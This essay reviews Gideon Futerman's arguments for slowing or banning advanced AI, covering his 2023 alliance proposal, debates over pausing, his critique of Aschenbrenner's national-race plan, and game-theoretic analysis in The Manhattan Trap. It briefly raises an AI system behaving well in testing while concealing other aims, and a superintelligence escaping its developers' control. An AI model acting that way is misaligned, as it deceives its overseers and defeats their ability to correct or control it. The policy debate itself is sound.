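# Gideon Futerman on slowing AI development instead of racing to build safe AGI

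## Futerman's first arguments for opposing AI development in public, 2022 to 2023

Gideon Futerman is a researcher on catastrophic risks who has argued since 2023 that people should slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, and should not count on a careful company or country to build it safely first. Most of his arguments appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In these arguments, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

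Futerman came to the subject from climate research. In 2022, Futerman's forum profile listed work on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, and on how it interacts with the risks of civilisational collapse and extinction. A later profile describes Futerman as a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, still working on geoengineering but also interested in AI governance. A third, later still, lists work on both slowing AI and geoengineering, and a gradual move towards insect welfare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists Futerman's affiliation as the University of Oxford. The latest dated description, from around April 2025, is on the author page *Gideon Futerman* in the online magazine AI Frontiers, which describes Futerman as an independent researcher on catastrophic risks from AI and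 geoengineering and a student at Oxford.

### Building it safely first

If somebody will build AGI sooner or later, and a badly aligned one could kill everyone, one natural plan is for people who take the danger seriously to first build one that works as intended. In practice, this meant researching alignment, taking jobs at AI companies in the hope of steering them, and staying on good terms with the people who ran them. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the AI safety field excluded the public by design and worked through researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach.

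The best defence of the plan is that a cap on computing power, or a campaign of public criticism, would most affect companies that already employ safety teams and care what safety researchers think. A company that denies the danger, or says that it is only building useful tools, may avoid the pressure. A slowdown in the United States alone could likewise let countries that the campaigners cannot influence take the lead. Researchers also have limited time, and may reasonably think that an hour spent on alignment techniques is more likely to matter than an hour spent trying to stop an industry. The forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that alignment research would itself stall in a pause, because plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy without new evidence to refute them. That last worry seems overstated, since researchers could keep experimenting with existing models.

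In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the plan in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained of a double standard among people who were willing to try designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world but thought it hopeless to persuade others not to build an unsafe one. Yet societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue the genetic modification of people, even though no explicit agreement forbids it.

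Grace also doubted that AI developers are in an arms race in the game-theoretic sense. In a toy arms race, each player loses 1 unit by building and a lone builder takes 10 from the other, so each does better by building regardless of what the other does. Suppose, however, that if either or both build, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the winnings and makes both players lose 10. A lone builder then loses 1 unit on average (half of +9 and half of −11), which is worse than the 0 that both get by abstaining. But if the other side builds, joining in loses 6 on average and abstaining loses 10, so each player does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, building alone is worse than abstaining together once the chance of catastrophe passes 45%. If each player would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, that threshold falls to just under 1%. The numbers are invented,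 as Grace says, but the example shows that racing is rational only under particular assumptions about how likely and how bad the catastrophe is.

Others were making similar arguments. The LessWrong sequence *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, in which every post is credited to Remmelt alone, includes a list of reasons why stopping AGI is "hard but doable".

### "We are fighting a shared battle"

On 16 March 2023, the week GPT-4 came out, Futerman published a more political version of the case in *We are fighting a shared battle*, posting as Deogin (2023). Futerman, who claimed no expertise in AI governance, addressed both AI safety researchers, who worried about extinction, and AI ethics critics, who worried about bias, surveillance and corporate power. The two camps were on bad terms, and many of the ethics critics thought talk of superintelligence was hype. The critics called language models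 "stochastic parrots", meaning machines that string plausible words together without understanding them.

Futerman argued that the two camps could oppose the same companies even if they disagreed about the technology. If the critics are right, companies use the promise of AGI as cover for the harm their products do now, and even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is close, the research is a gamble with everyone's life. In both cases a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, make the decisions, and nobody outside has any real check on them. Futerman saw this power to decide alone as the root of the harm.

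Besides arguing that AGI is dangerous, Futerman argued that companies had no right to impose that danger on others. They keep the profits and spread the risk over people who never agreed to it, while many of their own researchers put high odds on disaster and carry on. Futerman also thought the companies' conduct had not earned them trust. Google had fired prominent members of its ethics team, Microsoft had fired an entire ethics team, and half of OpenAI's safety team had left to found a rival. In Futerman's view, societies tolerate this out of habit, but they have broken such habits before, as when American governments broke up the trusts in the Progressive Era. This is the strongest part of the post, because a reader can accept it while rejecting every estimate of extinction risk. But it proves less than Futerman wanted, since the public might give its permission, and a parliament that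 approved AGI research after an open debate would have met the objection. To conclude that development should slow down or stop, Futerman still has to show that the danger is serious.

The post is unusual for its date because it targets research as well as products. Futerman argued against regulating only deployment (the release of a system), as many people favored, because research brings a company money and influence that it can use to push for release later. He also argued that deployment rules can fail, that an AI system might behave well in testing while concealing other aims, and that bad actors can get hold of a dangerous technology once it exists.

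Futerman named three aims that AI ethics critics and safety researchers shared: slower research or none, less hype, and public scrutiny of whether anyone should build advanced AI at all. In an alliance, the ethics critics would bring a better analysis of corporate power and a better record of countering hype, whereas safety researchers had arguably sped up the technology's development. The safety researchers would bring urgency and a habit of addressing problems at their source. The proposed tools included newspaper articles, protests, competition law, copyright suits, legal liability for harmful outputs, and controls on computing power. The list omits organised labour, on which Futerman's later plan relies.

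David Mathers, the first reader to object, pointed out that the dispute over "stochastic parrots" matters because if superintelligence is nowhere near, the expected harm of AI is much smaller. The benefits may well outweigh it, just as wind farms are worth building even though they kill some birds. Mathers added that the nuclear example supports keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, which is far narrower than opposing AI companies in general. Futerman replied that he wrote the post for people who already thought the risks too high, for whatever reason, and that the distinction matters little to them. That reply is fair, but it turns an argument about what AI companies deserve into advice for people who already oppose them.

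Another commenter, keller_scholl, objected that states had blocked the technologies on Futerman's list when they did not consider progress in them a core national interest. The American and Chinese governments both see progress in AI that way, so persuading them to forgo a militarily useful technology while tensions rise would be unprecedented. Futerman conceded that this might be "straightforwardly correct", with bioweapons control as a possible counterexample. Futerman also suggested that large general-purpose models might be no more useful to armies than specialised ones, and that neither government would want private companies to hold that much power. The point about private companies is plausible, but a government with that concern would have as much reason to take over the models as to stop them. Futerman did not address this until the 2024 writing on national security.

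A different complaint was that the alliance had no clear content. One forum reader went to the post looking for an account of what bridge-building would involve and found mostly arguments that people should work together. Protest and controls on computing power were already under way, and might be good ideas with or without an alliance. Another reader predicted that the camps would agree that companies should test their models for danger and then fight over which tests. Futerman answered that companies should run both sets, partly because both matter and partly because every extra hurdle slows the companies down. So the alliance did have content, which was to put obstacles in the companies' way, whichever camp proposed them. That suits someone who wants AI slowed, but gives an ethics critic who only wants fairer products little reason to join. Relations between the camps have since improved,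 if *The current AI strategic landscape* is right that safety advocates now take seriously social problems they used to play down. According to the same forum post, governments and companies increasingly favour acceleration.

### Opposing the technology outright

That October, Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, advised campaigners to word their demands as opponents of housebuilding in England do. These opponents never say they are against houses. They say they want to protect the countryside, and their Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system in which builders struggle to get permission. AI campaigners could likewise ask for independent audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for workers who lose their jobs to automation. A company that could not prove its model safe would then not release it, even though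 campaigners had never called for a pause.

Futerman was unconvinced, because the movements that had held back a technology had opposed it by name, as the campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power did. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, had called on Harvard to shut down its geoengineering project, SCoPEx. Futerman drew on another forum writer's study of the GM protests to suggest that injustice might rally people better than a technical demand. Futerman granted that "pause" might be the wrong word, and that Clare had useful ideas about concrete demands and possible allies.

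The evidence on public opinion mildly favours Clare. Survey researchers commenting under the post estimated that 51% of people would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% wanted AI regulated the way medicines are and 21% did not. Both policies have majority support, so bluntly demanding a pause is unlikely to alienate most people. Another commenter observed that the climate group Extinction Rebellion had demanded net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025, and that a 2050 target became mainstream politics. If radical demands help moderate ones gain acceptance, the movement needs campaigners who make each kind.

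Futerman's precedents are weaker as evidence that such a campaign would succeed. He lists movements that won but doesn't count those that opposed a technology outright and lost. He credited small coalitions with halting geoengineering development for at least a decade, but geoengineering had no customers or revenue, and so no industry to defend it. GM crops and nuclear power had industries behind them, and campaigners won only in some regions. A regional ban on reactors at least keeps them out of that region, but a regional ban on superintelligence would not protect the region from one built elsewhere.

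The dispute continued in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Outright opposition now had some support in Congress, though introducing a bill is easier than passing one. The bill targeted construction, the field from which Clare had drawn an analogy. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called pausing "bad policy and worse politics", a harsher judgement of the policy than Clare's.

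### Whether one country's pause would spread

If regional bans leave the rest of the world free to build AI, their effect depends heavily on whether other countries also hold back. In a comment from between late 2023 and mid-2024, Futerman wrote that a pause by one major power, such as the United States, China, Britain or the European Union, could be "pretty effective" with the right messaging, and that an American pause in particular might lead others to follow. A comment on someone else's post describes how a pause could spread. A superpower that came to treat its pause as a matter of national security would not tolerate AI development in the smaller countries under its influence, and would put economic and diplomatic pressure on them before risking a conflict.

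That explains how allies might come to cooperate, but not why a rival would. Rodriguez and Cox report the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's view that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow down with it. If he is right, an American pause would buy some time even if China refused. The benefit would shrink as China caught up, and a British or European pause would buy much less time, since neither sets the pace.

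The quality of the pause matters too. *We're Not Ready*, a forum post written with professed low confidence, treats a strong moratorium as good news, partly because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat is. It treats a pause as bad if it consists of executive orders that are patchily enforced and likely to fall at the next change of government. Futerman's argument therefore depends mostly on the proviso about doing it "in the right way", which the comment does not spell out. The closest precedent is probably Grace's example of human genetic modification, which countries avoid without having agreed to. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies was sentenced to prison. But several governments expect AI to give them an advantage within a decade, which none expects from edited babies.

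### How much risk is too much

None of these posts specifies a level of danger at which a company should stop. The closest Futerman came was in a 2022 exchange about climate change. Asked how much climate change adds to existential risk, Futerman guessed between under 0.01% and 2%, and put existential risk from all causes at 0.01% to 10% "or something", but expressed little confidence in putting numbers on such risks at all. Even 10% is well below the near-certainty of doom that some opponents of AGI profess.

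Futerman held more firmly that claiming something will not contribute to an existential catastrophe requires more evidence than claiming it plausibly could. He reasoned that catastrophes are likely to result from many stresses interacting in a connected world, so a simple model may make a single factor look harmless only because it omits the way that factor causes harm.

These comments were about climate, so applying them to AI is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The 2023 post calls it a political choice to keep building more powerful systems when the dangers are apparent, "or merely plausible or possible". By that standard, developers have to show that a system is safe, while critics only have to describe a plausible way for it to go wrong. But slowing down also has plausible dangers. Careless developers might catch up with careful ones, or an AI that would have reduced other existential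 risks might arrive too late. Plausible danger is therefore a reason for concern about both building and slowing down, and the standard favours restraint only for someone who already assumes that not building is the default and that developers must justify building. Futerman did assume this, because nobody had given the companies permission.

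## July 2024: the case against treating superintelligence as a national race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, turned the idea of building AGI first into a plan for the US government. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) extrapolates from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each roughly threefold a year, and calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It argues that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research, make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence by the end of the decade. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned that the essay relied on a lot of speculation but considered it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling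 each other.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, big enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqis 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and that China could take that lead by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms.

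Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because whoever secretly built a few would dominate everyone else. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, an AI treaty would have the same weakness. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead and use part of that lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once China could see that it had lost, America would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits.

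Futerman replied in July with *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024). The post argues that talking about superintelligence as a national race helps bring about the race Aschenbrenner describes.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The reply uses securitisation theory, an international relations approach to studying how people come to accept something as a threat to survival. Someone with authority declares that a thing people value, most often their state, may not survive. If the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject. Futerman's examples include the COVID lockdowns and the detention of terrorism suspects without trial.

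Futerman concludes that the number of people a danger kills does not determine whether it counts as a security threat, and that how people came to see it as one needs explaining. If pollution from a coal power plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But it might bomb a launch site across the border if a missile fired from there killed five of its people.

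But a missile also reveals hostile intent and suggests more missiles may follow, so the neighbour has good reason to fear it more, whatever anybody says about it. Futerman accepts that material facts make some issues easier to securitise, but calls the social construction "decisive". One commenter, Charlie Harrison, doubted this and suggested that military and economic incentives could influence governments at least as much as rhetoric about AGI. Harrison is probably right, but Futerman's warning holds as long as what experts say makes some difference.

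Futerman had already used the theory against a critic of pausing. In a September 2023 forum debate, Nora Belrose predicted what would happen if some Western countries paused AI development. They would leave chip research out of the pause, so hardware would be much better by the time it ended. Reckless researchers would move to labs abroad, and hostility between pausing and non-pausing countries might lead to war. Commenting on that essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, Futerman objected that these harms assume governments with different views of AI. A government that ignores chips and lets companies relocate regards AI as important but not exceptional, much like climate change, whereas one prepared to fight over a breach regards it more like nuclear weapons and is unlikely to overlook chips. War also requires other countries to want AI enough to defy such a government.

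Futerman granted that each harm was plausible by itself but denied that all of them could be likely. That is a good reason not to add up the harms on Belrose's list, but one scenario could still turn into the other. Belrose expected tension to build as the non-pausing countries caught up, so a government that ignored chips in the first year of a pause could threaten war over them in the fifth.

### Earlier threats to humanity

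Futerman turned to the political scientist Nathan Sears for historical evidence. Sears's thesis asked why great powers so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following year. The thesis covers ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

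In Futerman's account, two ways of describing the danger competed in these cases. Under humanity macrosecuritisation, people see a threat to all of humanity and usually favour mutual restraint. Under national securitisation, they see a threat to their nation, usually from a rival, and favour getting ahead. Futerman argues that where the great powers adopted national securitisation, they failed to deal with the danger to everyone. He counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes for humanity macrosecuritisation.

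The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. Futerman thinks superintelligence may be easier to negotiate over, because nobody has it yet, so nobody would have to disarm first. He answered readers who feared there was too little time for diplomacy by pointing out that governments had formulated and negotiated the Baruch Plan in only a year.

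Ten cases is a small sample, and they are not all independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. In the successes, the great powers also seem to have given up relatively little. Industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Biological weapons are hard to aim, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making them after signing the treaty that banned them. Non-proliferation let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. None of the ten is a clear case of rival great powers together giving up a weapon that each expected to be decisive.

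Futerman later complained that Aschenbrenner had offered no convincing record of success for the national approach. But Aschenbrenner does offer one, nuclear non-proliferation. He says America led in nuclear technology, offered other countries help with its peaceful uses, and backed the resulting rules with military power. Both men cite non-proliferation in support of their own side, and Aschenbrenner's reading fits it at least as well as Futerman's.

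It is also unclear whether describing threats as national causes the failures. In the abstract of Sears's thesis, reproduced in the forum post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the central dynamic is great-power consensus or rivalry. Governments that already distrust each other will probably both talk about national survival and refuse to disarm, in which case changing how they talk would achieve little. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also stress structure, arguing that policymakers in a system of states are inclined to "eternalize" threats to everyone. The remedy for nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) depends chiefly on restoring relations between the great powers. The history gives some reason to distrust hawkish experts who promise safety, but much less reason to think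 that different language would have saved the Baruch Plan.

### America or humanity

Futerman counted words in *Situational Awareness* to show which side Aschenbrenner takes. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Three of the seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the danger AGI poses to humanity. These counts are weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner often writes "mankind" instead of "humanity" and devotes a chapter to controlling superhuman AI.

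He writes that "the United States must win", and the scenario that worries him most is an adversary stealing an AI capable of doing AI research. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he sums up his position, "AGI Realism", in three tenets. The first two are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. The third, "We need to not screw it up", covers the danger of losing control of the technology.

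Stephen Clare objected that Aschenbrenner wants an American lead to protect everyone. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants people to remain free to experiment. Futerman replied that a race run for humanity's sake has the same effects as one run for the nation's. That is fair about the risks, but Clare's point also concerns the benefits. A dictator with superintelligence might be impossible to remove, and preventing that could justify some extra risk. In another comment, Futerman guessed that it would probably be better for the free world to have relatively more power, but he did not trust the American security services to preserve a free and plural society.

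Aschenbrenner also presents his plan as a forecast. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Yet the same chapter calls the project the only sane option. Futerman argued that the government was unlikely to start such a project unless people like Aschenbrenner persuaded it to. A commenter called jacobjacob, who agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, similarly felt that he had written the essay to make its story come true. Joseph Miller answered that the essay made empirical claims, and that critics should say which ones were false.

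*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It also says that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response he expected. That supports Futerman's view that a national project was not inevitable, and suggests that a widely read essay has limited power to create one.

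### Pauses, treaties and the price of AGI

Futerman accused Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning. In Futerman's account, Aschenbrenner rejects a pause as "clearly not the way", builds AGI Realism on that rejection, and then uses AGI Realism to explain why America cannot pause. This describes the closing chapter fairly, but Aschenbrenner gives a separate reason in his passage on treaties, where he argues that each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear the other doing so.

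Clare quoted the passage and said that Futerman had treated a question about incentives as a choice between narratives. Futerman conceded the oversight, saying he was "not actually sure how I missed that paragraph". He still thought a few sentences were not enough to dismiss a treaty, and argued that states which mainly want to avoid being attacked may settle into stable restraint. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of international cooperation.

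In a second reply, Futerman called instability the best argument against the hope that a shared sense of danger would lead to an agreement to halt AGI, but said this does not mean governments should race. They could regulate AI as they regulate other technologies, or treat it as a threat to humanity without signing a treaty. This is a real gap in Aschenbrenner's case, although ordinary regulation would do little to reassure a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's own figures also weaken the argument that countries would cheat on an agreement. He expects the largest training cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, and a country would struggle to hide that from a rival's satellites.

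The huge cost of AGI also led Futerman to argue that states might sacrifice little by holding back. If AGI is very expensive, few countries or companies can build it. If it costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner thinks, only an enormous government project could build it, and a government would fund one only after deciding that national survival depended on it. Without that decision, AGI would arrive much later, and states that agreed to forgo it would avoid a large expense and a danger they might never have wanted to take on.

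That argument works only while the cost stays out of reach of private companies. Aschenbrenner expects AI revenue to draw many trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, with much of the money coming from business. At his estimated rate, algorithmic progress would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost in about four years, even if computing budgets stopped growing. A government that expected to gain military dominance might also willingly spend a few trillion dollars. High cost probably makes a short delay easier, but it does little to support a lasting ban.

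### A project behind closed doors

Aschenbrenner wants AGI researchers to work in a secure government facility, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and with less freedom to leave. He argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to the most powerful weapon in the world. Governments at least have courts, legislatures and officers who can refuse illegal orders. This argument is awkward for Futerman, who complained in 2023 that a handful of companies were making decisions for everybody.

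Futerman answered that secrecy would leave the public with even less say. The public seems to take the risks of AGI more seriously than governments do, so excluding it would remove pressure for caution. People inside the project who urged restraint could also lose their influence, as the atomic scientists who wanted safeguards did. Futerman did not object to better cybersecurity or limits on the spread of models, but thought governments could introduce both through normal politics.

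A secret project could still take safety seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven features to reduce the risks. Officials could adopt such features from the start, but the people running the project would have to want them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the features worked.

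Futerman also doubted that America would ever use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. These cases suggest that a security establishment can believe it is racing when it has no close competitor. A government that had spent trillions of dollars because it believed falling behind meant destruction would then have to decide it was safe to wait. This is a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's plan than the word counts are, because the plan is safe only if the leader slows down. Futerman added that a nuclear-armed rival might attack before the leader reached that point.

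In the comments, Futerman also questioned the value of cybersecurity. If China can steal whatever America builds, America gains less by rushing ahead, so weak security might make a pause more likely. Futerman even thought that sharing models with China might be good. But weak security could also let North Korea or a terrorist group obtain the models, and a pause would have to prevent that too.

### How hard alignment is

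Seth Herd, another commenter, accepted that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case by treating a national race as the only conclusion an informed person could reach. Herd still thought Aschenbrenner more likely to be right about the best course, but stressed that the question was very uncertain. A reader called Phib had favoured the national approach after reading *Situational Awareness*, and felt "a little chastened" by Futerman's reply. Phib traced the disagreement to the difficulty of alignment. Aschenbrenner thinks the problem is solvable and that a few extra months of work at the right moment could make the difference, which many people who want to stop AI do not believe.

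Phib's diagnosis explains much of the dispute. A country with a two-year lead can delay for at most two years before its rival catches up. If alignment takes six more months, the country can win the race and still build a safe system. If it takes ten years, the lead runs out long before alignment is solved, and it matters much less which country builds the system that escapes control. Futerman expected alignment to be harder than Aschenbrenner did. He admitted that the case against Aschenbrenner would not convince someone who firmly assumed that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy, and that an American lead matters most because it would produce the freest and best future.

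Clare thought Futerman still had to show that a national race is more dangerous than an attempt at cooperation that might fail, because such an attempt could spread the technology or help to entrench an authoritarian order. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) similarly ask of Sears's earlier work whether security policy in humanity's name would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Futerman replied to Clare that permanent totalitarianism was not obviously more likely under global cooperation than under a race, and that a race might be the wrong choice even if no pause could last. Futerman has a good case on the last point if alignment is hard, because the impossibility of a treaty would not make winning the race safe.

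## August to December 2024: slowing, a lasting ban, and whether rival states could agree

In his July exchange with Clare, Futerman had defended both ordinary regulation and an agreement to halt AGI, without always distinguishing them. In a short EA Forum post in August 2024, he separated the two and suggested that people stop using the word "pause", which can mean either a moratorium or slowing. A moratorium is an international ban on developing superintelligence that is intended to last. Futerman treats it as a theory of victory, an account of how the world ends up safe for good. Slowing covers any measure that delays superintelligence, which gives people more time to solve alignment or build better institutions.

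Rules that nobody calls a pause can still slow AI development. A government might require companies to prove that their models are safe, which the companies might be unable to do. A leading country might cap the computing power developers may use, and others might copy it. Legal liability, limits on data or expense could also hold developers back. Concerns about biosecurity, cyberattacks or fairness might be enough to make governments act, even if they don't fear extinction. Futerman thought such measures could plausibly delay AGI by years or decades, but not hold indefinitely.

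| | Moratorium | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The great powers have to agree | One leading state or company can start alone |
| Enforcement | Strict, perhaps with an implied threat of force | Needs no threat of force |
| Sovereignty | A new international body overrides states in this area | Resembles what governments already do |
| Closest precedents | Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons | Limits on nuclear energy, human cloning and bioweapons |
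| Verification | May need new technology, including advanced AI built for narrow tasks | Existing technology is enough |
| Durability | Has to survive changes in how people build AI | Targets present methods, and each measure helps a little |

According to Futerman, the word "pause" misleads people in two ways. Some think slowing is too hard because they believe it requires a strict global agreement. Others think a moratorium is easy because they assume successful slowing would turn into one. Under this distinction between slowing and a lasting ban, the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops that Futerman cited in 2023 are precedents only for slowing.

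### How long a ban could last

Futerman imagined that a moratorium could start weak. At first it would only have to stop people from building AGI with something like today's methods, and he did not think stopping them would be especially difficult. Later it would need much stronger enforcement than international law now allows, and would have to bind private companies as well as states. He had little sympathy for the idea that such an institution would make totalitarianism more likely.

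A reader who supported a moratorium of years or decades objected to an indefinite one. The reader argued that if science and technology keep advancing, AGI will keep getting easier to build, so the authorities will have to watch more people and computers, and eventually all of them. The alternative is to halt scientific progress in general. The reader considered both outcomes existential catastrophes because of the potential humanity would lose. Universal surveillance might also lead to a halt in scientific progress, since much of science is probably out of reach without superintelligence.

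Futerman replied that the ban could hold as long as the technologies and institutions that enforce it improve faster than the means of building superintelligence. This would mean drastically slowing one part of science, but perhaps not the rest. He doubted that people need an autonomous superintelligence to make most discoveries, given enough time and good narrow AI. He argued that a civilisation that progressed slowly could still flourish, and that insisting on reaching every possible technology means valuing progress for its own sake. He was unsure how long a moratorium could last, but said he was moving towards supporting an indefinite one, and that if it were feasible, "timescales well beyond decades would be very desirable".

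The reply is convincing about values. A future with less technology than physics allows isn't obviously a catastrophe, and it may be worth accepting to avoid extinction. But the reply rests on a disputed practical assumption, that enforcement will stay ahead. Suppose that superintelligence would cost $1 trillion to build today, and that a determined group could hide a $1 billion project. The cost would then have to fall a thousandfold before the group could build it in secret. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, that takes a little over six years. If the ban cuts the improvement to 10% a year, it takes about 72 years. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a ban lasting "well beyond decades" would have to almost stop the relevant research. Much of that research is mathematics and programming that people can do anywhere.

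Staying ahead may also require the surveillance that the reader feared. Monitoring would intrude on hardly anybody if it covered only a few hundred data centres, but on everyone if it had to cover every capable computer. Another forum writer was less worried about tyranny, because people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. But this also suggests that a ban would collapse once enforcing it became oppressive.

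### Accepting the case for a race

Any moratorium would probably have to begin with an agreement between the United States and China. In December, Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap* with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. The paper considered whether each side would be tempted to cheat, a question Clare had said Futerman passed over.

The paper accepts the assumptions behind the race and argues that they count against racing. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The other assumption is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival, a view of international politics called defensive realism.

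If both assumptions hold, a state that sees its rival close to superintelligence stands to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it its independence. It might then use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the rival's data centres and chip factories, betting that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of such an attack. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to beat. The United States might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety. Better security against spies would not remove the risk either, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal the technology.

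The next danger is that the developers lose control. A system that could overpower every army and every other AI would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would also probably have improved very quickly, so methods that controlled its predecessors might fail with little time to replace them. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but end the passage by calling the probability high. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that a system able to give such an advantage is more dangerous than one that isn't.

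Even a controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy at home. Whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. To prevent this, the system might have to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should, and designing it that way would take public debate as well as engineering. A race leaves no time for that debate and creates a motive to avoid it. In 2023 Futerman complained that companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Here that complaint becomes a national security argument that should trouble anyone who wants America to win in order to protect democracy.

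### When restraint pays

Given these dangers, two racing states would both be better off if both held back, but that doesn't mean either will. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the version of Grace's toy arms race without a catastrophe, both still race. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, like her version with a catastrophe. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

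Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a state gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races. It prefers restraint (4 to 3) if it is certain the other will hold back, and racing (2 to 1) if it is certain the other will race. If it is unsure, let q be the chance that the other side holds back. On average, restraint is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so restraint is the better choice when q is more than one half.

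If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and everything else stays the same, racing is worth 2 + 3q, which beats the 1 + 3q from restraint at every value of q. No amount of trust then makes restraint the better choice, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. The trust required climbs steeply as the payoff rises from 3 to 4. At 3.5, a state has to be 67% confident that its rival is holding back, and at 3.9, 91% confident. At 4, even certainty gives it no reason to prefer restraint.

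So the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about what a state gains by racing when nobody else does. Katzke and Futerman say it gains less than it would from mutual restraint, because it risks war, loss of control and a coup to obtain security that it already has. This follows if states want only to survive, but a government may also want wealth, or an end to the rivalry on its own terms. Even a purely defensive government may trust its own dominance more than a rival's promise, because a rival that holds back this year may race in ten years.

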